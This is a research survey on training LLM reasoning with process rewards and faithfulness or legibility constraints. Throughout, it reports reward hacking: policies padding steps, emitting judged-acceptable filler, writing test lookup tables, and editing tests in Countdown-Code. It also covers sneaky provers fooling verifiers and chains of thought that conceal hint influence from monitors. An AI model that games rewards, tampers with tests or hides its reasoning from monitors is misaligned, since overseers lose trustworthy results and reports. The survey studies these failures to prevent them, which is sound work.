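Suppose the reward is the share of steps that a checker marks as correct. A policy tries a problem in four steps and makes a mistake in the last one, so its answer is wrong and its reward is 0.75. In another attempt, it makes the same mistake but splits each of the three correct steps into four trivial ones, so 12 of 13 steps are correct and the reward is 0.92. GRPO compares the two attempts and makes the padded one more likely, even though both answers are wrong.

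*ScalePRM* (2025) documents this kind of padding in actual training runs. Under a different reward formula, the models instead put the whole solution into one step, which earned a perfect score if the checker approved it. Without restrictions on format, they also appended unrelated problems they had already solved.

Other researchers saw different versions of this failure. In *Stop Summation* (2025), some policies wrote thoughts about the problem without ever solving it, because the checker scored such steps highly. When the researchers doubled the weight of the process reward in one run, training collapsed at step 365. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), policies learned to give empty or nonsensical responses that earned high scores. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), the reward rose quickly while the policy repeated itself and its accuracy fell. DeepSeek gave reward hacking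 as one of its reasons for not using process reward models to train R1.

In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed one such collapse from start to finish. They rewarded Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, only for its reasoning, not for its final answers. A larger language model judged the reasoning in each solution as fatally flawed (0), largely correct (0.5) or fully correct (1). Accuracy on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, rose to 44.0% over the first 300 training steps. Then the solutions grew longer, because the judge gave long ones better grades. After step 600, accuracy fell from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward climbed to its maximum. By then the model was writing memorized filler unrelated to the question, and the judge approved it even though the judge's prompt included a reference solution.

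### Tying the process reward to the answer

Tan and colleagues tried multiplying the two rewards, so that good reasoning was rewarded only when the answer was right. This prevented the collapse but barely improved on rewarding answers alone, with a best accuracy of 46.7% against 46.3%. Their own method, PAPO, adds two GRPO weights. The first is based on comparing right answers with wrong ones. The second is based on comparing the reasoning of the right answers with each other, and is zero for wrong answers.

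To see the difference, take a group of eight attempts: two with right answers and sound reasoning, two with right answers and minor flaws, and four with wrong answers. The methods give these weights:

| Method | Right, sound reasoning | Right, minor flaws | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rewards multiplied | +1.5 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| PAPO | +2.0 | 0 | −1.0 |

PAPO reached 51.3%. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the gain to groups in which every attempt is right. A model trained on answers alone learns nothing from these groups, and by the end of their run 69% of attempts had a weight of zero. With PAPO, the model can still learn from differences in reasoning. But according to their formulas, multiplying the rewards gives the same weights as PAPO in those groups, yet multiplication brought almost no gain. PAPO's advantage over multiplication must therefore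 come, at least initially, from groups that mix right and wrong answers.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses a different repair, outcome-conditioned centering, in a method called PROGRS. The method keeps the process scores of wrong solutions but subtracts the average score of the wrong solutions in the same group. It leaves the scores of correct solutions unchanged.

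One example problem asks for the maximum of (wx + xy + yz)/(w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. One solution assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The process reward model gives this solution 0.736 because it is tidy and mostly plausible. The wrong solutions in its group average 0.643, so centering, which subtracts that average, leaves it with a bonus of 0.093.

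Suppose two of eight attempts were right and the process score counts in full. Each wrong attempt then gets a GRPO weight of about −0.58. Without centering, the tidy wrong solution gets a total weight of −0.58 + 0.74 = +0.16, so training makes it more likely. With centering, it gets about −0.48, so training makes it less likely.

Centering limits exploitation but doesn't eliminate it. If all the attempts in a group are wrong, only the centered process scores determine the update. This lets the policy learn from problems it can't yet solve, but the update also reinforces a padded wrong solution if it scores above the group's average.

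Rezaei Ravari and colleagues center rewards by subtracting a fixed number from wrong attempts only. This makes wrong answers less rewarding and changes what the policy learns, which is probably the main reason the method works. They also argue that centering only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true if they subtracted the number from every attempt.

Their experiments support this. On MATH-500, the same 500 test problems that OpenAI used, PROGRS scored 74.9% and a version without centering scored 67.8%. Training on answers alone, with the same number of attempts per problem, gave 68.4%. On this test, the same process reward model therefore helped when the researchers centered its scores, but was useless or slightly harmful when they used the scores directly. The uncentered version did beat answer-only training on some other tests.

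### Training comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Two more experiments used step-level rewards with small models. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) varied the balance between step and answer rewards. *Step-GRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined the scores of individual steps into a single reward for the whole solution. All figures in the table measure only final-answer accuracy.

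| Experiment | Policy and training data | Source of process reward | Test | Comparison score | Score with process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palandye and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | Match with reference steps | GSM8K | 53.8% (answers only) | 63.7% |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardest level of MATH | Process reward model, 7 billion parameters | MATH-500 | 68.4% (answers only) | 74.9% |
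| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, 20,000 mathematics problems | Judge model, 20 billion parameters | OlympiadBench | 46.3% (answers only) | 51.3% |
| Li and colleagues | 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, about 11,000 problems | Process reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | AIME 2024 | 28.7% (before training) | 36.7% |

Palandye and colleagues found the largest effect among the comparisons with answer-only training, but their step reward contained a lot of extra information. A program compared each calculation with those in GSM8K's reference solutions. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer, so the "process-only" reward also included most of the outcome reward. The model scored 61.1% with 90% of the reward's weight on steps, 57.4% with an even split, and 49.3% with only 10% on steps, which is worse than with answers alone. Palandye and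 colleagues suggest that the two signals conflicted, but chance differences between runs could also explain the low score.

Rewarding only the steps did not make the reasoning more valid, although the paper's abstract claims higher step validity. In a small sample of 45 questions, about 10 of the process-only model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 18 for answer-only training. The process-only model wrote long solutions that contradicted themselves more often. When the answer received 10% of the reward weight, about 27 solutions were sound, and accuracy was less than 3 points below the process-only score.

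The results for PROGRS vary between tests. On problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), it scored 59.0%, compared with 52.0% for answer-only training that used twice as many attempts per problem. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it scored 10.7%, slightly below the 12.3% of answer-only training with equal attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, it scored higher than an answer-only baseline on MATH-500 (81.5% to 77.3%) but lower on the AMC problems (57.0% to 66.0%). Small test sets make such reversals more likely, and the average across tests is more informative than any one of them.

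PAPO has the strongest evidence for a general gain in plain accuracy. Tan and colleagues tested five policies on six benchmarks, with three random seeds, and PAPO scored higher in 28 of the 30 comparisons. One policy, SmolLM3-3B, came from outside the Qwen family. The Qwen2.5 models' average gain in mathematics rose with size, from 2.1 points at 3 billion parameters to 3.6 at 7 billion and 4.9 at 14 billion. Programming scores also improved, although the policies had trained only on mathematics.

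They also tested whether any variation in reward among right answers would have helped. Replacing the judge's grades with random scores gave worse results than answer-only training. Rewarding length among right answers briefly raised accuracy to 47.0%, but it then fell to 40.5%. The content of the judge's grades thus seems to matter. Explicit checks of the work appeared in 47.7% of PAPO's solutions, compared with 22.7% of those from answer-only training, though a written check can be wrong.

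Li and colleagues' evidence is harder to interpret. Their reward divides a weighted average of the step scores by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. Three perfect steps score about 0.57 and ten score about 0.39, so padding lowers the reward and merging steps raises it. The full training reward also depends on getting the right answer and using the required format. On the AIME 2024 problems, the trained model used an average of 2,779 tokens, down from 11,815 before training.

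Most of their baselines were published models trained on other data, so we can't tell how much of the gain on AIME 2024 came from step rewards. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 8 points is a difference of two or three problems. Their comparison of ways to combine step scores is more informative because the policy stayed the same. The weighted average did better than the minimum, mean or maximum. Rewarding the highest step score brought little improvement, which makes sense because one good step is enough to earn the full reward.

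### Proofs and right answers reached by invalid steps

Accuracy alone can conceal bad reasoning, so some researchers also measure how often a solution reaches the right answer by valid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies solutions that jump to the right answer without deriving it. In one example, a model tries two pairs of functions, finds that neither satisfies an equation, and then abruptly proposes the correct pair. It checks that pair only for n = 1 and declares the problem solved.

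They suspect that the model often recalls the answer from memory. When they prompted it for answers without any reasoning, the correct one was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faulty reasoning that still reached the correct answer. This correlation might also reflect approximate methods or easier problems. Whatever the cause, answer-only training rewards a recalled answer as much as a derived one.

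To penalize such jumps, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem. A rubric might require, for instance, a proof that covers all cases. They then trained a smaller reward model to grade solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. Finally, they trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same 9,000 problems for 200 steps, one with the rubric reward and the other with a reward for correct answers.

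Both plain and checked accuracy improved, and checked accuracy improved more. On AIME 2024, the chance of at least one fully valid solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The reported gaps between plain and checked scores imply that the plain figure rose from about 58% to 84%. These figures measure success over many attempts and are weak evidence of how often a single answer is right. The rubric-trained model also led in plain and checked accuracy at every smaller number of attempts, on all four test sets.

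In the solutions the researchers analyzed, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer derivations with more places for small slips. The experiment's main weakness is that Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the examples that trained the reward model, and judged the final solutions. Human checks found no bias toward the rubric-trained model, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of rubrics from the benefit of a stronger teacher.

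For proofs, the distinction between process and outcome partly disappears, because the reasoning is itself the output. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to score proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, and used its scores to train a model that writes proofs. An early version of the verifier could earn full reward by correctly scoring a bad proof as 0 while inventing the flaws it listed.

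The researchers therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the flaws the verifier listed were real and justified its score. With this constraint, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the improvement may be somewhat inflated because the second checker supplied both the reward and the quality ratings. The verifier's scores were as accurate as before.

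The proof writer also had to assess its own work. The quality of the proof made up 76% of its reward, and an accurate, justified self-assessment made up the other 24%. A model that wrote a worthless proof scored 0 if it called the proof perfect and 0.24 if it correctly explained why the proof failed. The best strategy was to find and fix the flaws before submitting, since a correct proof with an accurate assessment scored 1.

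The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Human experts graded the proofs, which came from a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem, checked each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. The experiment shows that a proof-level reward can be part of a very capable system, but not how much the reward contributed, because Shao and colleagues did not train a matching model on final answers. An outcome-only baseline would be hard to define for the many proof problems that have no final answer to reward.

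### Label cost, extra information and checker quality

Whether step feedback is worthwhile depends partly on how the developer counts labels. Uesato and colleagues point out that a final answer takes one to four tokens of human supervision per question, while a worked solution takes hundreds. OpenAI collected more than a million step labels and kept about 800,000. Later researchers have replaced most of this labor with computation. Some estimate a step's quality from sampled continuations, which Li and colleagues note can require over 20 times as many attempts as outcome supervision. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead takes step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs.

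The training comparisons usually leave out the compute used to run the checker. PROGRS used a process reward model almost five times the size of its smaller policy, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues acknowledge that this can greatly increase the compute needed for training. They compared methods at an equal number of attempts, and an answer-only run with the same total compute might have narrowed the gap.

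Process rewards also tend to add information that the baseline never receives. Palandye and colleagues used the steps of reference solutions, Tan and colleagues showed reference solutions to the judge, and Mang and colleagues used rubrics from a stronger model. A fairer baseline would learn from the same material in another way, such as by imitating the reference solutions before training on answers. Uesato and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this comparison. After both models had imitated human solutions, training on step scores rather than final answers reduced errors from 20.2% to 17.6% with majority voting, but made almost no difference with single answers. The benefit was much smaller than the 10 points that Palandye and colleagues found on the same dataset, although the models and training methods were very different.

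The quality of the checker can also change the result. Mang and colleagues tested how well checkers could identify correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, using a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. An existing process reward model scored 0.38 and their rubric-based one scored 0.69. Tan and colleagues raised accuracy on OlympiadBench from 51.3% to 54.7% by using a larger judge and a finer grading scale. A disappointing result from a weak checker is therefore limited evidence against step feedback, and a good result may depend on a checker that would be unavailable for harder problems.

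Uesato and colleagues also point out that the difference between process and outcome supervision may be larger outside mathematics, in tasks where bad conduct can improve the measured outcome. For example, an assistant can get higher ratings by manipulating its users.

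## Experiments that require faithful or readable reasoning

Feedback on steps rewards valid reasoning, but a valid solution can still be hard to follow and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Some developers therefore also train for legibility or faithfulness. In the experiments so far, this training lowered one model's accuracy by about 20 points, did not lower the accuracy of others, and made one small model more accurate when its prompt was misleading.

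### Prover-verifier games and the legibility tax

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school word problems and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer because the model solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct. They judged solutions from before the training reliably, but were slower and less accurate with later ones, especially on problems that the model often got wrong, where a reader's check is most useful.

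The researchers addressed this with a prover-verifier game, in which one model writes solutions and a much smaller one judges them. In each round, they first trained the verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the prover to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in a "helpful" role and incorrect ones in a "sneaky" role. The sneaky solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so it learned to catch them. The reward didn't measure readability directly, but the researchers expected it to emerge because a small verifier can tell a sound solution from a convincing wrong one only if the sound one is easy to check.

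The benefit carried over to the human contractors, who judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately with each round. By the end, these solutions were as legible as those from before training. The model had also become much better at the problems, but not as good as the one trained only on final answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only on final answers.

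Part of the tax may come from the way the game rewarded the prover. The reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was from the batch average. A helpful solution that scored below average got −1, whether it was right or wrong. One that scored above average got the difference if it was right and minus the difference if it was wrong. A right solution that scored 0.2 below average would therefore get −1, while a wrong one that scored 0.3 above would get −0.3, so training would discourage the right one more. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but then the verifier did not steadily become harder to fool. They suspect that the two provers settled into different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

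The helpful and sneaky provers were also a single model with two prompts. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped at the end of each round, possibly because it shared weights with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers. Training went similarly with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and produced a weak prover whose output was hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover led to strong performance but poor legibility.

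### Rewriting the solution afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues thought their measurement might overstate how much readability hurts performance, because the model had to use the same text to solve the problem and to explain its solution. They suggested training one model to solve problems however it could and a second to make its solutions readable.

Kim and Lee trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, to get right answers, and then stopped training it. They trained a translator, based on the same model, to rewrite the solver's solutions by playing a prover-verifier game against a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one.

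On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the solver with the translator got 56.9%, a difference of one problem. A model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%, and the untrained model got 9.6%.

The match between the first two figures is almost guaranteed if the training works. In the faithful role, a translation that changes the solver's answer gets a reward of −2, even if the solver was wrong. On the test problems the translator kept the answer 99.8% of the time, so it could hardly raise or lower the solver's accuracy. The experiment needed to show that the translations are easier to check, and the evidence for that is thin. Kim and Lee ran no tests with people, but they observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round to find convincing fakes.

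The gap of nearly 35 points between the translator system and the ordinary game also has more than one possible cause. The ordinary prover had to write its proof immediately, while the translator worked from a finished solution. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of reasoning before the proof could have been another main cause of the tax. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary prover that can reason privately first.

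Separating solving from translating has two drawbacks. The system generates two texts for every problem, so it needs more computation at inference, which resembles what OpenAI researchers call a monitorability tax. The reader also sees only a justification written after the solver has answered. Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its answer matches the solver's, which is a far weaker standard than requiring the text to reflect what produced the answer. If the solver had copied its answer from a leaked key, a translator could meet this standard with a tidy proof that never mentions the key.

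### Rewarding reasoning that other models can continue

Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, tried to make reasoning more faithful. They assumed that if a chain of thought really leads to its answer, another model should be able to continue it from partway through and reach the same answer. In their method, REMUL, a speaker model writes its reasoning and an answer. A program cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models continue from each cut without access to the answer. The speaker earns a point for each of the nine continuations that reaches the speaker's answer, whether or not that answer is right.

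The researchers trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, on 1,250 reasoning questions and tested them on four other sets of logic and deduction problems. To measure faithfulness, they added a hint to each prompt, such as a user's guess at the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model cited the hint as the reason, and they counted how often it did. The table gives simple averages over the four tests.

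| Training | Qwen3 accuracy | Qwen3 hints disclosed | Phi-4 accuracy | Phi-4 hints disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 65.9% | 51.5% | 56.7% |
| Right answers only | 54.0% | 63.6% | 54.6% | 55.3% |
| Listener agreement only | 48.1% | 69.9% | 49.3% | 60.4% |
| Both in one reward | 49.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 56.3% |
| REMUL (trained separately) | 53.0% | 68.4% | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Disclosing hints only | 46.4% | 78.4% | 47.4% | 65.6% |

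Rewarding only listener agreement lowered accuracy by 3.2 points for Qwen3 and 2.2 points for Phi-4, compared with no training. This is unsurprising, because clear reasoning earns all nine points even when it leads every listener to the same wrong answer.

Adding points for right answers to the same reward left accuracy below its starting level and eliminated the gain in disclosure. Sivakumaran and colleagues found that agreement and correctness each rose when they trained on that reward alone, but when they combined the two, agreement rose more slowly and correctness stagnated. They conclude that the two signals conflict. Their choice of weights may have made this worse. According to their formula, a right answer earned 3 points and agreement earned up to 9. A wrong answer that all nine continuations reproduced therefore got 9 points, while a right answer that five reproduced got 8, so GRPO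 would favor the wrong one. A larger bonus for right answers might have worked better.

REMUL avoids the problem by training for the two goals in turn. After the agreement training, it fine-tunes the model on correct answers, counting errors only in the answer and not in the reasoning. This step trains a small set of added weights and then merges them into the model. Accuracy recovered to 1.8 points above the original Qwen3 and 1.5 points above the original Phi-4, and both models still disclosed hints more often than before.

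REMUL thus has a negative alignment tax compared with an untrained model. But a developer would more likely compare it with training on right answers, which makes the tax positive, at about 1.0 point for Qwen3 and 1.6 for Phi-4. These averages are imprecise because three of the four tests have only 120 to 250 questions. On the largest test, with 3,259 logic puzzles, training on right answers led by 2.6 and 1.7 points. The study didn't test a model that received only the final fine-tuning on answers, so it's unclear how much accuracy the listener training itself added or removed.

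When Qwen3 had to answer from only part of its reasoning, the REMUL-trained model needed more of the reasoning to answer correctly than the untrained model did on three of the four tests. This suggests that the training did not mainly teach the speaker to announce its answer in the first few lines, which would have been an easy way to win agreement.

The last row of the table shows the danger of training on the measure itself. Rewarding the models for disclosing hints raised disclosure more than any other method, but accuracy fell by over 4 points in both. Qwen3's answers also became less sensitive to mistakes that the researchers inserted into its reasoning. Its answers should have become more sensitive if the model had come to rely more on what it wrote.

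### Changing the update and leaving the reward alone

In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, the study with the hinted arithmetic problems, Jia and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful chain of thought. It must be sufficient, meaning that someone who reads only the reasoning can tell what the answer will be. It must be complete, meaning that once the reasoning is known, the prompt gives no further information about the answer, so a hint that changes the answer must appear in the reasoning. The reasoning must also be necessary, meaning that changing it would change the answer. The manager's memo about the friend's son meets only the first requirement. A reader could infer the decision from the memo, but it leaves out the friendship, and a different memo would not have changed the outcome.

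P is the prompt, C is the chain of thought and A is the answer. Sufficiency means that the uncertainty H(A | C) is low. Completeness means that I(P; A | C), the information the prompt adds about the answer once the reasoning is known, is close to zero. Necessity has no such formula because it concerns what would happen if someone altered C. Jia and colleagues estimate it from how strongly small changes to each token's representation would affect the answer.

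Their most successful training method, CoT Gradient, keeps GRPO's attempts, rewards and weights for attempts unchanged. It alters which tokens can shape the update. A layer of a language model applies the same weights to every token, and normally the tokens of the prompt, the reasoning and the answer all contribute to the adjustment of those weights. CoT Gradient computes the layer's output as

Y = (X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) sg(W) + b.

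Here X holds the token representations, W is the weights and b is an added constant. The mask m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for all others, and ⊙ applies it token by token. The function sg leaves W's value unchanged but makes training treat it as fixed. The two parts add up to the usual XW + b, so the model's output does not change, but an update can change W only through the reasoning tokens. Training can therefore no longer directly reinforce copying a hint from the prompt when the model answers.

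The researchers tested this on three tasks. In the first, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters solved arithmetic problems whose prompts included a guess by "a Stanford professor", which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but mentioned them rarely and erratically. Its overall accuracy leveled off near 75%, which is what it would score by always copying the hint, and most of the alternative methods ended up there too. On problems with wrong hints, CoT Gradient was substantially more accurate than ordinary training and the three other methods tested. CoT Gradient and those three methods all made the model mention hints more often.

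Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because wrong hints are rare. Suppose a model solves all of the 75% of problems that have right hints. If it goes from solving none of the problems with wrong hints to solving 20% of them, its overall accuracy rises only from 75% to 80%. As in the hint model, the same improvement would matter much more in use if most hints were wrong.

The second task was code repair. Gemma 3 models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters received a faulty program and the tests that determined the reward. They could pass by fixing the program or by writing a lookup table that returned the expected result for each test. With every method, the 4-billion-parameter model soon passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, and lookup tables became common. In one published example, all four models wrote a lookup table even though the prompt told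 them not to.

CoT Gradient therefore made no apparent difference to true performance on this task, but it usually made the cheating visible to a monitor reading the model's reasoning. The ordinarily trained model wrote generic remarks about edge cases in its reasoning and put the lookup table only in its answer, while the CoT Gradient model usually built the table in its reasoning too. This disclosure was limited, because in the published example the model also described its program as a "corrected version".

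For the third task, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of ordinary training throughout. The researchers then tested both models on 1,000 other problems with wrong hints added. Both models followed these hints about equally often, but the ordinarily trained model revealed this less and less often as training went on. In the CoT Gradient model, about 90% of the responses that followed a hint reflected it in the reasoning.

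### Rewarding consistent reasoning about images

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The tasks were simple, such as counting objects or saying which of two is closer to the camera. The paper uses "faithfulness" to mean only that the conclusion of the written reasoning matches the answer.

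Even this weak condition often fails. One test began a model's reasoning with the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of a picture. The model continued the argument and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on right answers alone, its accuracy rose while its reasoning generally became less consistent with its answers. The reasoning may matter little on such tasks. The researchers also tested five published models that other teams had trained to reason about images. One of them, ViGoRL-Spatial, became more accurate on all five main benchmarks when they suppressed its reasoning.

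They next changed the reward so that a right answer earned credit only if the reasoning agreed with it. This helped keep the two consistent, but it caused problems when they combined it with training meant to make the model robust to misleading text. In that training, 40% of the spatial and counting examples came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning, half of them true and half false, so that the model would learn to check text against the image. With the ordinary reward, this had made the model much more resistant to false captions. With the consistency reward, training collapsed, and the model simply followed the true captions and openings, which earned it full credit without any checking.

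The apple example suggests why. Under the ordinary reward, a model can ignore a false opening, answer correctly and earn full reward. Under the consistency reward, it has to contradict the false opening in its reasoning, which these models found much harder than following a true one. The constraint therefore removed the shortcut of ignoring the opening and left following it as the most reliable source of reward. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such training can't produce both robustness and consistency unless the base model can already tell good context from bad. They also found that the choice of random seed sometimes mattered more than the choice of training data, which makes any single comparison in the study uncertain.

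### Limiting the length of the reasoning

Developers usually limit the length of a chain of thought to save computation. Some researchers have worried that this would remove steps that a monitor needs. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 2,223 competition mathematics problems. It compared three methods of limiting length. The first cut off every attempt at a fixed length. The second stated a target length in the prompt and penalized departures from it. The third rewarded right answers for being shorter than other attempts at the same problem.

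To measure faithfulness, other models predicted how the trained model would answer a question similar to one it had already answered. The score is the share of prediction errors that disappears when the predictors can read the trained model's reasoning. For the original Olmo3-7B, the predictors were right 64.2% of the time without the reasoning and 77.9% with it, so the reasoning removed 13.7 of the 35.8 percentage points of error, for a score of 38%. After training with target lengths, Olmo's reasoning was around 70% shorter and its score was about 21%.

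The faithfulness score fell in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and length setting. The trained models had become less consistent, giving different answers when the researchers asked the same question repeatedly, and no explanation can make such a model fully predictable. Missing text was usually not the main cause of the lower scores. Changes in the score had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in consistency and only 0.46 with changes in length.

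When predicting diabetes from patient records, the original Olmo gave its most common answer 99.4% of the time, and a version trained with target lengths did so 83.5% of the time. The trained version still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. A shorter chain of thought can also be more informative. Rewarding relative brevity made Qwen3-8B's reasoning 65% shorter and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%.

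The effect on accuracy is less clear, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues focus on how well the reasoning predicts the answers, not how often the answers are right. Some models did become easier to mislead. In one test, they added a sentence to medical questions saying that doctors most often diagnose a particular condition, which was always a wrong option. This raised the probability of the wrong answer by 25 percentage points in the original Olmo and by 39 points after training that rewarded relative brevity. Qwen3-8B's susceptibility changed little.

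Monitors lost less than predictors. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave a monitor only the chain of thought and scored, from 0 to 1, how well it detected that something in the prompt had influenced the answer. When the influence was a user's opinions, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version. With the misleading medical sentences, the shortest target length lowered the score by more than 0.2 in all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 in Qwen3-4B. The shortened reasoning often still mentioned the misleading sentence but presented it as agreeing with a diagnosis the model had supposedly reached by itself.

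### What separates the costly cases from the free ones

Accuracy fell most clearly when the reward could rank a wrong attempt above a right one. This could happen in the prover-verifier game when the right solution was unconvincing, and under REMUL's joint reward when the listeners agreed on a wrong answer. Rewards for listener agreement alone did not depend on correctness. Kim and Lee's translator, which started from a fixed answer, and CoT Gradient, which left the ranking of attempts unchanged, did not measurably reduce accuracy. PAPO, which grades reasoning only among right answers, fits the same pattern.

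The vision-language experiment shows that avoiding such rankings isn't enough. Its reward gave credit only for right answers, but the model still learned a shortcut. Doing the task also has to be the easiest way to satisfy both the constraint and the answer check, and in this experiment true captions were an easier way.

The experiments that found no loss of performance also imposed weaker requirements. Kim and Lee did not constrain the text in which the solver worked out its answer. Jia and colleagues made the reasoning more revealing, but did not require it to be easy to follow. Kirchner and colleagues required the model's actual working to be checkable by a much weaker reader, and found a substantial loss of performance. DeepSeek also constrained the working itself, by rewarding R1 for keeping its reasoning in one language, and reported a slight loss. The experiments that found no loss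 do not show that a model can think in text that is both faithful and readable to people without losing accuracy.

The studies also measured different things, mostly in small models.

| Study | Largest model trained | How the study measured legibility or faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | GPT-4 family, size undisclosed | Whether people can judge a solution in 45 seconds |
| Kim and Lee | 7 billion parameters | Whether the translation keeps the solver's answer |
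| Sivakumaran and colleagues | 14 billion | Whether the model discloses hints, and whether its answer depends on its reasoning |
| Jia and colleagues | 12 billion | Whether shortcuts appear in the reasoning, and how information reaches the answer |
| Zhao and colleagues | 7 billion | Whether the reasoning's conclusion matches the answer |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | 8 billion | Whether the reasoning helps to predict other answers or reveals outside influence |

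These measures can give conflicting results even for the same model. Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions with hints, using only cases where the hint had changed the answer. According to four judge models, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3%. Measures based on uncertainty and on sensitivity to tokens ranked the models in the same order, but a measure that compares the model's answers with and without access to its reasoning reversed it. A constraint that improves faithfulness under one definition without hurting task performance may therefore have achieved little under another.

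Increasing model size could help or hurt. A more capable model might find it easier to be both correct and clear, which would reduce the performance lost to the constraint. But it might also be better at satisfying a verifier or listener without becoming more faithful. Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, but none of the six studies varied the size of the trained model widely enough to show which effect is stronger.

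## Experiments that penalize reward hacking

A model can reveal its cheating and continue to cheat, as the code-repair models trained with CoT Gradient did when they wrote out their lookup tables. Other experiments are designed to stop the cheating, most often by subtracting reward when a monitor detects it. The training score usually falls, because hacking was the easiest way to raise it. True performance rose in several of these experiments and fell in others, depending largely on how accurately the monitor distinguished hacks from honest work.

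### How hacking displaced honest solving in Countdown-Code

Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on the arithmetic puzzles of Countdown-Code, in which a model can edit the test that determines its reward. Only two of the models learned to hack when trained with reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the puzzles even though they could also edit the test.

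The researchers then gave the models worked examples to imitate before reinforcement learning, as developers often do. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) passed only because o4-mini had tampered with the files, but they were enough to change the later training. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not hacked before, hacked 96.3% of the puzzles, so it solved at most 3.7% honestly. Its true reward fell as the hacking spread, as did Qwen3-8B's. Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same examples but hardly hacked.

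GRPO can replace a skill the model already has with a hack. Suppose that five of eight attempts at a puzzle are hacks, two are honest solutions and one is an honest failure. Each of the seven passing attempts gets a weight of about +0.4, and the failure gets −2.6. The five hacks total +1.9 and the three honest attempts total −1.9, so the update favors hacking even though the model solved the puzzle twice. Once all eight attempts are hacks, every weight is zero, so the update no longer pushes the model back toward honest solutions.

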